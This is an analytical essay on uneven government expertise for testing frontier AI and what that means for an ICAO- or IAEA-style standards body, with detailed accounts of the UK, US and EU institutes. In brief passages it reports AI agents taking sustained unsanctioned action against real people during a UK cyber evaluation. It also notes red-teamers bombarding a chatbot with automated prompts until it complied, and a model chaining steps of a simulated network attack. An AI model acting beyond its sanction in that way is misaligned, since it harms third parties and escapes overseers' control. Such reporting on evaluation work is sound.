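# Uneven frontier AI expertise among states and what it means for an intergovernmental safety standards body

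## What a standards body of states needs from its members

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer chemistry questions and work through long tasks on a computer, and only a small number of companies make them. Since the same abilities could help someone do serious harm, many researchers want states to agree on safety rules for them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies. Hatz found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that nuclear institutions appear to be the most popular template when the concern is global catastrophe or international security. Other writers look to civil aviation.

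Aviation and nuclear safety each have an intergovernmental standards body, an organisation of states that adopts technical rules for its members to apply. Before the body adopts a rule, a standards committee of experts, usually nominated by governments, drafts or reviews it. Each country's national regulator then applies the rule. This is the public authority that licenses and inspects the activity in that country and, unlike the international body, can stop it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates British nuclear sites.

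### ICAO and the IAEA

States created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, through the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which they drew up at Chicago in 1944. ICAO now has 193 member countries and manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness, air traffic control and accident investigation. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, states "will conform" to a Standard, because safety or regularity requires everyone to do the same thing, but "will endeavour to conform" to a Recommended Practice. A newly adopted text takes effect unless a majority of states registers disapproval. A state may then lawfully depart from a Standard, but only if it notifies ICAO of how its own practice differs. Formal penalties are limited.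 ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions suspending a defaulting state's vote and, at the end of a dispute procedure, closing other states' airspace to an airline that defies the ruling. States face a more ordinary pressure from the Convention's rule on recognition, which requires them to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only where the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum.

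The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and now with about 180 member states, has weaker rules. Its Statute empowers it to set safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property. It has published more than 200, which are mainly for national regulators and cover every peaceful facility or activity that can expose people to radiation (IAEA, 2024). Member states may choose whether to adopt them. The IAEA's *Safe Use of Nuclear Technology* explains that the standards bind the agency in its own operations, and bind states only in operations that the agency assists. Some gain force through other bodies' rules. Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, gives the example of the agency's transport regulations, which feed into the dangerous-goods rules of ICAO and its maritime counterpart. States can also join treaties, such as the 1994 Convention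 on Nuclear Safety. Tonhauser, then a senior lawyer at the agency, thought that non-binding texts sometimes do better than treaties: 94 states had made a political commitment to a 2003 code on radioactive sources, while only ten had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the same period. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since the convention was nine years old when the count began and many interested states had presumably joined already. The agency's safeguards inspections, which check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, are separate from its safety standards and rest on separate agreements.

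### Drafting, judging and applying a standard

A member state may help draft a standard, judge someone else's draft well enough to accept or oppose it, or apply the adopted text at home. These tasks require different knowledge, as ICAO's language rule shows. Since March 2008, ICAO has required pilots and controllers in international aviation to show that they can speak and understand the language they use on the radio, which for much international traffic is English. They must reach at least Level 4 ("operational") on a six-level scale.

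Drafting this rule took knowledge of how radio conversations go wrong. Pilots and controllers already had set phrases for routine messages, but they often didn't use them. RMIT's *English Language Proficiency* cites a 1992 study of real exchanges in which speakers, native and non-native, departed from the set phrase in 70 per cent of the utterances that called for one. Set phrases also don't cover unexpected events, and ICAO wanted a standard of plain language for those, according to International Airport Review's *ICAO language proficiency requirements*. A chronology by ICAO (2008) lists accidents alongside the rule's history, including the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The drafters then had to turn a general worry into criteria that an examiner could test, for example that at Level 4 an accent may interfere with understanding "only sometimes". Elizabeth Mathews,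 a specialist in applied linguistics, led the international group that did this work, and a United Airlines captain represented the airline pilots' federation in it. A small group could do this on behalf of everybody, though it took time. The ICAO Assembly asked for action in 1998, the Council adopted the rule in March 2003, and it became applicable five years later.

To judge the draft, an aviation authority needed someone who could read it closely and who knew how many of the country's pilots and controllers the rule would affect, how well they spoke English, who could teach and examine them, and how long that would take. It did not need anyone who could design a language scale. With those facts, an authority could have replied that it accepted the required level of English but could not meet the deadline. In 2022 the United States and Thailand submitted a draft resolution to the ICAO Assembly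 saying that states should comment on proposed amendments "fully and in detail", or at least say whether they agree, and should have at least three months to do so. Their draft resolution also notes that many states find it hard to keep pace with frequent amendments.

Some states seem to have realized late what the language rule would require of them. IFALPA's *ICAO New Language Requirements* (2007), a bulletin from the pilots' federation, reports that several states tried to postpone the rule at the Assembly of September 2007, four and a half years after adoption. They may have objected earlier and lost, but it is at least as likely that nobody at home had counted how many controllers the rule would affect.

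Applying the rule was by far the largest job. A regulator had to write it into national requirements, find examiners, test every licence holder concerned and keep those who failed off international work. *Speak Up* (Werfelman, 2011) collects what governments told ICAO about their progress. Nepal had reported an "acute shortage of manpower" and had since identified three basic trainers in aviation English. Russia had 150 instructors at 30 centres, but only about 2,000 of the nearly 5,500 controllers it had cleared to work in English had shown Level 4 proficiency. Cuba had got almost 99 per cent of its 309 pilots and 247 controllers through testing, which it said took significant time and money. By July 2010, more than two years after the rule became applicable, 54 states reported that they complied. Even the United States, which already required its pilots to know English, had notified ICAO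 of a difference from the rule to gain an extra year to put the endorsement on their certificates (FAA, 2008).

Applying a standard can also require more judgement than is apparent from its text. Nobody regulated the companies that sold aviation English courses and tests, and ICAO had reports of substandard testing. An authority without language specialists could hardly tell a sound test from a poor one. ICAO therefore began endorsing tests, so that states could choose from a list. Participation was voluntary for test providers, but the scheme moved one kind of expertise from national authorities to ICAO.

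### Two different failures

ICAO and the IAEA can rely on national authorities because those authorities already employ people who license pilots or inspect reactors. The same people sit on the committees that write the standards and then enforce them at home. For frontier AI, only a few governments have such experts. An AI body might, for example, want every developer to test new models before release for the ability to break into computer networks. The people drafting that rule would need to have built such tests and seen them give misleading results. Judging the draft would require someone who can tell whether the proposed pass mark is meaningful, and applying the rule would require staff, tools and access to the model. Private companies hold much of this knowledge. Hatz reviews critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, who cite the large role of non-state actors in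 AI research as one reason the comparison fails.

Uneven expertise could let a few states dominate the committees while the rest sign what they are given. It could also leave most states unable to apply the standards, whoever wrote them. Discussions of fairness in AI governance easily confuse these two problems, which call for different remedies. A seat on the drafting group would not have given Nepal any English teachers, and a state can apply a standard very well without having helped write it. Travel money, briefings and help with reading drafts work against domination, but a state needs inspectors, equipment and legal powers to apply a rule.

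Drafters from well-staffed authorities may misjudge what other states can implement. According to the American and Thai paper, some recent ICAO standards had dates that "were not achievable from the outset, on a global scale", and ICAO may have assessed their impact badly. A state that cannot apply a standard will also find it harder to judge the next one, because it has no experience of its own to draw on.

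If some states cannot apply an AI body's standards, the harm to the body depends on what those standards require of a country with no frontier developer. They could require the developer's home state to examine the model and all other states to recognise the result, much as states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates. Only a few states would then need laboratories, but the rest would have to trust those states' skill and honesty. If each state had to examine every model on sale in its territory, most would immediately fail to comply. Hatz, drawing on the literature, notes that schemes relying on a "club" of advanced states may deepen the division between states with the technology and states without it. Critics make the same charge against the nuclear regime.

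### How to tell whether a few states dominate

A small group of states dominates a standards committee if it regularly gets its own text adopted when other members want something different but lack the means to change the outcome. Evidence could refute a claim of domination under this definition.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Each state's members on the committee, and how many of them attend | A state may stay away because the subject does not concern it |
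| Drafting and chairing | Who wrote the first text, who chaired, who revised it | A drafter may be writing down what others asked for |
| Comments | Written comments from each state on each draft, and the number of silent states | Silence may mean consent, or that nobody read the draft |
| Disputes won | Points on which states disagreed, and whose position prevailed | Objections that a weak state never raised do not appear |

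Disputes won is the measure closest to the definition, but it is hard to score. AeroSafety World (2007) reported that the ICAO Assembly rejected proposals to abolish the language rule's 2008 deadline but changed what late states had to do. Those states got until March 2011, on conditions. In 2010 China asked for three more years or other transitional measures. ICAO kept the 2011 date but urged a "flexible approach" to late states. It also recommended that governments, where necessary, waive the requirement to keep their airlines out of airspace where controllers had not met the standard, provided that the late state had published its plans and notified its differences. The strict side formally won both times, but the late states got a good part of what they wanted. Anyone who counts disputes has to decide beforehand whether to score the formal decision or the practical result.

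Arguments about domination tend to begin with seats, probably because seats are easier to count. A large share of seats does not by itself prove that a standard is biased, in the sense of burdening outsiders or sparing insiders without a safety reason. Seats often reflect interest in the subject. The IAEA invites all its member states to nominate experts to its safety committees, yet in 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members and the others about 35 each, which Tonhauser attributed to varied interest in the subjects. A seat is also not always a national vote. The commissioners who oversee most of ICAO's technical standards "do not represent their countries", according to Flying's *Do You Know ICAO?*. That is the formal position, and a commissioner whose government nominated him may still see a problem as people at home do. Even so, the number of commissioners from a country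 is a poor measure of its votes.

The experts may also have been right. The language rule is harder on countries where English is not the mother tongue, as China told the Assembly, but pilots and controllers need a common language for situations the set phrases don't cover, whoever sits on the committee. Bias is more likely in the timetable. Philip Shawcross, who headed the international association for aviation English, said that bringing so many people to Level 4 "in much under a generation" had never been feasible. If the drafters underestimated the task because the people they knew best already spoke English, that would be a bias that counting seats could neither show nor rule out. The American request for an extra year is weak evidence against this, since it suggests that the timetable was not set to suit the United States.

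The division of seats, equal or unequal, doesn't show how much each state contributes to the standards. Every state may have the right to send an expert to a committee, but if each pays its own costs and the meetings run only in English, as Tonhauser described at the IAEA, a few delegations can still do most of the writing.

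## Which governments can examine a frontier AI model

The British and American governments appear to be the only ones that have repeatedly tested frontier AI models before release. The European Union has stronger legal powers over developers than either country's institute, but in September 2026 it was still building the facilities to test the most advanced models itself. Nine other governments have an AI safety institute, or at least an office, that is meant to test advanced models or study their risks. Most of the nine publish little about their staff or tests. China is one of them, and because it also has leading developers, its government may be able to do much more than outsiders can see.

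How much an institute can learn about a model depends on what the developer provides. Anyone can question a released model, but developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model can do. Developers therefore often give American government evaluators versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A government that can use only the public version is running a weaker test, however good its staff.

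### Countries with frontier developers

American and Chinese companies make almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosted 15 per cent.

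These figures show where companies build AI, which is a poor guide to what governments know about it. Private firms made 91 per cent of the notable models in 2025, and the companies being evaluated also design most of the safety tests. A government can hire from the firms on its territory and put pressure on them, but it doesn't automatically acquire their knowledge.

A developer's home state has some control over foreign access to its models. In June 2026 the American government placed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, which cut off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An AI standards body would have to account for this control, because a home state that can block exports may also decide which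 other states can check the developer's claims.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science department. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders include people who previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British signals intelligence agency. AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

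The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how four of the institute's experts responded when a chatbot refused a dangerous request. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it complied. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it shares its results with the developers so that they can fix the gaps. According to the report, the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their safety procedures but not their training methods.

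An evaluation from April 2026 illustrates what this kind of body can do. Anthropic had announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. Its researchers tested the model on short hacking puzzles and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Unlike separate puzzles, a long simulation can show whether a model can link many small successes together.

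Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. On average it got through 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's summary. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. The comparison with earlier models is still informative, because AISI had put them through the same simulation. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, which it could not have done without an existing simulation and staff who knew how to run it.

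Such tests are also costly. Models that act through software tools over many steps tend to solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing time, so a low-budget test can make a capable model look safe. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has also reported that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October it described the security changes it had made since, and the work that remained. If this can happen at one of the best-funded institutes in the world, a ministry starting from nothing should learn to contain a model before it tests one for dangerous abilities.

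AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and it apparently lost some of that access in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web, which had not independently confirmed the report, quotes one policy analyst who sees this as the start of a trend and calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems premature, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier, and one withheld model may reflect a single company's decision. But the British government had no legal means of reversing that decision.

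### The American centre

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, and had just signed new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the centre's responsibilities have no basis in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June to change that.

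The centre did this work on far less money than Britain's AISI. Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, an American think tank, puts the total at $15 million for the 2026 financial year by adding that year's share of a government loan. It estimates that the centre would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. IFP is arguing for a bigger centre, and its estimate covers work well beyond model testing, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how well the centre tests models. The centre's forty evaluations on a small budget suggest that money is a poor measure of capacity. The centre probably gained a lot from having the main developers in its own country and from borrowing evaluators from other agencies.

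The centre's capabilities have since become harder to judge. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, a new director was fired within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. The tests may be continuing in private, but other governments can neither use nor check the results, so for them the effect is much the same as if testing had stopped.

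The centre also has an official mandate, under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. An American expert from the centre might well give an AI standards committee honest technical advice, but other delegations would know about this mandate.

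### The European Union

The EU has taken nearly the opposite course and begun with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It would need a safe place to do that, and in September the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's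 *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Counts of the EU AI Office's staff vary with what they include. According to a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office has more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units for compliance and the most advanced models, and says about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030.

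The Commission has had more trouble than Britain getting access to models. It tried for weeks in the spring to get access to Mythos and failed, though OpenAI did share a cyber model with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Germany's cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic but also got no direct access, The Decoder reported. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. The spring failure is little evidence of how effective the Commission's new powers are, because they took effect only in August.

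### Eleven bodies compared

The table lists these three bodies alongside eight others. A dash means that no public information was found. The government may keep the information secret, or nobody may have collected it.

| Government | Technical staff | Annual budget | Powers over frontier models | Access to unreleased models | Published evaluation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | Over 100 | £66 million | None | Yes, voluntary; reportedly not Mythos 5.1 | Many model tests, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |
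| United States (CAISSI) | — | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | None of its own | Yes, voluntary | Several model tests, but publication has stopped |
| European Union (AI Office) | Over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical | — | Demand information, evaluate, restrict, fine | Weeks of requests for Mythos failed; OpenAI shared a cyber model | Helped run the cybersecurity part of a joint test |
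| China | — | — | — | — | — |
| Japan | — | — | — | — | Co-led two joint tests |
| Singapore | — | — | — | — | Co-led two joint tests; paper on testing whole systems |
| South Korea | — | — | — | — | Took part in two joint tests |
| Canada | — | — | — | — | Took part in two joint tests; paper on what to disclose |
| France (INESIA) | — | — | Held at EU level | — | Took part in two joint tests; paper on limited resources |
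| India | — | — | — | — | — |
| Kenya | — | — | — | — | Took part in two joint tests |

Japan and Singapore have evidently done more than the other governments in the lower part of the table, but there is no public record of either testing a frontier model before release. The empty cells for China are the hardest to interpret. The Star lists China among the countries with an institute similar to Britain's, and Chinese companies produce leading models that its officials could presumably obtain. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Chinese officials examine the models closely or mostly rely on what the companies tell them.

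### The international network and its joint tests

Ten of these institutes and offices cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It does not adopt rules for states, though some proposals would have such institutes help write standards.

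The network's joint tests are the best public evidence of what the smaller members can do. The network held the first in November 2024. In the second, from February 2025, members compared how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Australia contributed with help from researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

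The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the same three countries led it (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The published participant lists for these two exercises do not name the United States, although it belongs to the network and has one of the two most experienced institutes.

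Both exercises were meant to improve testing methods. They don't show how much each participant contributed, or whether Kenya or Canada could obtain an unreleased model and judge it alone. But in language testing, a small institute may know something that a large one doesn't. According to the UN report, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile payment scam in an East African language. A Kenyan evaluator would be more likely to recognise that scam than someone in London.

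In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. The guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out the most a model can do, and keep proper records. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers published by several members. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while holding back details that would help an attacker. The French institute, INESIA, recommended that an evaluator with limited time, staff and computing power begin by working out which decision the test will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those show something.

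INESIA's advice is sensible, but AISI's warning about light tests points to a risk in following it. If a light test understates what a model can do, a small institute may find no sign of danger and stop testing when a richer one would have continued. The small institute could reduce this risk by using a larger institute's published results to decide which light tests to distrust, but it would still depend on the larger institute's willingness to publish.

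### What other governments can see

The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the report, some disclosures are mandatory, but "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel thinks that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill without the kind of independent assessment that is usual for medicines and aircraft.

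The British and American governments produce their own test data, but on models that developers have agreed to lend them, so they still depend on the companies' choice. The EU's binding requests are a clearer exception, though the EU first sent them two months after the report came out. Even a cooperative developer may not give enough access for every method. For example, the panel describes tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity while it answers. Independent evaluators can use these tools on a closed model, whose files the developer keeps private, only if they get deeper access.

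The panel also concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It later returned to the subject in a brief on capacity building. A rough count is consistent with this conclusion, since 156 of the 193 UN members have no body on either the network's list or The Star's. The lists cover the 27 members of the EU and ten other states, including China and India, which appear only on The Star's list. They may miss some bodies, and most EU members share the AI Office but lack comparable expertise at home.

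Figures on computer emergency teams give another hint of the gap. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. He was citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These teams respond to problems such as security breaches, and a country could have dozens of them without one person able to test an AI model. The totals also don't measure the size of the teams, and there are many more high-income countries than low-income ones. The figures are more relevant to whether a country can act on a warning. If AISI finds that a model can break into company networks, a country without response teams will struggle to respond, even if it receives the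 full report.

### Is it only "a handful of states"?

The phrase "a handful of actors" best describes who builds frontier AI, and the UN panel uses it for those that have trained frontier models. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) likewise wrote in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a small number of nations and large companies could afford to develop such models. Neither claim establishes who can examine them. Britain accounts for few of the world's frontier models, yet it has the best-documented government testing programme. But it had advantages that most countries lack, including a large AI research community and a prime minister who took a personal interest.

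Public evidence indicates that only two governments can test frontier models before release, though about ten have contributed to test methods through joint exercises. A government with good staff and enough computing power can also examine models that anyone can download, without asking any company's permission. AISI found that the leading models of this kind in mid-2026 performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, so such a government can study something fairly close to the frontier. AISI also gives away much of its testing software, so a new institute doesn't have to write its own.

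A stronger objection is that counting institutes leaves out skilled AI researchers whom governments don't employ, and many countries have them. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Chile, Pakistan and Uganda. This is only suggestive, because the panel was chosen to cover subjects from child safety to economics, and the list gives each member's country rather than employer. Kerry and colleagues also call Europe a centre of AI research, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that after recruiting 27 technology specialists, the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. One of the unit's early recruits came from AISI. To some extent, governments compete with each other for the same people, as well as with companies that offer some of them millions. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders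 up to £145,000 a year, which many governments could not match for a civil servant.

The British case suggests that a determined government can build technical capacity fairly quickly when researchers are available. The government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. It could recruit abroad, and it had money and the companies' cooperation from the start. A country that has good university researchers but lacks these advantages could still nominate a researcher to a standards committee, but that would not give it the staff or the access to models it would need to apply the committee's rules at home.

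## Who writes the standards at ICAO and the IAEA

ICAO and the IAEA both ask governments to nominate the experts who work on their standards, but other people make the final decision. An ICAO draft goes from a panel of specialists to the Air Navigation Commission, then to all 193 member states for comment, back to the Commission, and finally to a vote in the 40-state Council. At the IAEA, specialist committees review a draft before and after governments comment on it, but member states don't vote on most finished standards. The rules of both organisations give technically strong states some extra weight. Those states probably have even more influence over the drafting, but there is much less public evidence about that.

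### How a weather rule goes through ICAO

ICAO recently amended Annex 3 to the Chicago Convention, which covers the weather services that international flights rely on, and added a first edition of detailed procedures for aviation meteorology. According to *Making SARPs*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, such work can start because ICAO, a state or an outside organisation has noticed a problem. The Air Navigation Commission must approve the task, normally through a "job card" that describes it, before any panel can begin. A government that wants a new rule therefore has to convince the Commission that the problem deserves a panel's time before it can argue about the text.

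The Meteorology Panel, which drafted the changes to Annex 3, is one of 19 expert panels listed in ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels*. The others cover subjects such as airport design, accident investigation and remotely piloted aircraft. Governments and international organisations nominate panel members, who should give their own professional opinion rather than their nominator's position. Each panel elects one of its members as chair, and ICAO's Secretariat provides a secretary.

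The Commission reviews a panel's proposals twice. After the preliminary review, ICAO sends the draft to every member state in a "state letter", usually with about three months to reply. The Commission considers the replies in its final review and settles the text it will recommend to the Council. It doesn't approve every proposal it receives. IFATCA (2025) reports being surprised when the Commission withheld support in a discussion of a proposed study group on human factors.

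The meteorology proposals also brought changes to four other annexes, on aircraft operations, telecommunications, air traffic services and aeronautical information, and to three further sets of procedures. To judge the whole package, a government needed meteorologists and people who knew flight operations, radio communications and air traffic control. A large authority can divide such a draft among its departments, but in a small one the same few people may have to read all of it, along with every other state letter that arrives around the same time.

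ADS's *ICAO updates air navigation and safety standards* (2025), a notice from the British aerospace trade association, reported in April that the Council had adopted new standards on several subjects, including weather services. These almost certainly included the Meteorology Panel's amendment. Article 54 of the Chicago Convention makes the Council responsible for adopting standards, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the whole Council, which was 24 of 36 members at the time and is 27 of 40 now. The detailed procedures have a lower legal status and need the approval of only a majority of the Council's members.

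Member states can still stop an adopted amendment if 97 of the 193 register disapproval. Article 90 gives them three months after ICAO submits the text to them, or longer if the Council allows it. They seem never to have done it, which is unsurprising, since someone would have to organise nearly a hundred governments within a few months. A state that wants different wording has a much better chance of getting it while the text is still a draft.

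A state that argued against a standard and lost can still notify a difference, as the United States did over the language rule. Under Article 38 it has 60 days from the adoption of an amendment to give notice or explain what it intends to do, and it doesn't need permission. This probably makes drafting less bitter, because a government can let a text through and then opt out of part of it. But to notify a difference, a government has to understand the standard and its own practice well enough to know that they differ.

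ICAO says a change typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. The language rule took more than twice as long, and frontier AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

### Council seats

Article 50 of the Convention requires the Assembly to give adequate representation on the Council to states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and states whose election ensures that every major region has a seat. The Convention sets no traffic or spending threshold for the first two groups.

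In the September 2025 election to ICAO's Council, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States won seats as states of chief importance in air transport. Twelve others, among them Egypt, India, Nigeria and Singapore, won seats for their contribution to air navigation facilities, and fourteen won seats for their region. The Assembly elects all of them, and each member state has one vote, so even the largest aviation powers need the support of countries with hardly any aviation industry. Russia failed to get enough votes in 2022 and has had no seat since.

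Voting power alone could not explain domination by the ten states of chief importance. They can neither pass nor block a standard by themselves, since 14 of the Council's 40 members would have to withhold their votes to prevent a two-thirds majority. They do have the advantage of expecting a seat at almost every election, while smaller states take turns, and a delegation that stays for decades learns how the organization works.

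The Council has just grown from 36 seats to 40. African governments had campaigned for more seats at the 2025 Assembly, arguing that they needed a stronger voice in shaping rules that affect the world's fastest-growing travel market (The Standard, *Africa cites growth in push for greater representation at UN's aviation body*). An extraordinary session of the Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to figures from Ethiopia's foreign ministry (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026). The new members will serve until the next regular election in 2028 (Thome, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026).

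### The Air Navigation Commission

The Commission recommends the technical text, so its membership is a better guide to who shapes standards than the Council's. Under Article 56, member states nominate people with "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics", and the Council appoints commissioners from among them. Commissioners serve three years, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, and the Council chooses the Commission's president each year.

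An amendment to Article 56 that raises the number of commissioners from 19 to 21 is now in force. States signed it in Montréal in October 2016, and on 12 June 2026 Ecuador deposited the last of the 128 required ratifications, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026), which reprints ICAO's announcement. ICAO's list of commissioners for 1 October 2026 still had 19 names, so the Council had apparently not yet filled the two new places.

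Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, does not list the United States, China, Russia or Australia as parties to the *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 56 of the Convention*. Their absence did not stop the enlargement, and it may reflect slow parliamentary procedure as easily as reluctance to share seats. On a strict reading of Article 94, an amendment binds only the states that have ratified it, but a commission can hardly have 21 members for some states and 19 for others. The founders of an AI body might note that adding two seats can take almost ten years when a treaty fixes the number.

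The list for 1 October also gives the state or group of states that nominated each commissioner. The table compares this list with the Council the Assembly elected in 2025.

| Position on the Council | Number of states | States that nominated a commissioner, alone or jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Chief importance in air transport | 10 | 9 |
| Largest contribution to facilities | 12 | 6 |
| Geographic representation | 14 | 2 |
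| No seat | 157 | 15 |

Italy is the only one of the ten leading states without its own commissioner. Of the fourteen states with regional seats, only South Korea and Uganda have their own commissioners. Fifteen states without a Council seat are also represented on the Commission. Thirteen of them share a commissioner with their neighbours, in one group that runs from Iceland to Latvia and another that includes Austria, Ireland and Portugal. The other two, Côte d'Ivoire and Russia, have their own commissioners, so a country that has lost its Council seat can still have its nominee on the Commission.

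Europe and Africa each won eight of the 36 Council seats in 2025, but European states nominated six of the 19 commissioners and African states nominated two. "European" here refers to the states represented in the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which does not include Russia. ECAC's notice *Assembly elects eight European States to the new ICAO Council* lists the eight that won Council seats. Africa has 54 of ICAO's 193 members, so its share of the Commission is less than half its share of the membership.

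This could happen because the Council prefers candidates from large authorities, or because few African governments put anyone forward. ICAO does not appear to publish the names of unsuccessful candidates, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. The second is plausible because the Commission usually meets for three sessions a year, each lasting about nine weeks, including a three-week recess. A government that nominates a commissioner must spare an experienced specialist for much of the year, and an authority with only two such people may reasonably decide to keep both at home.

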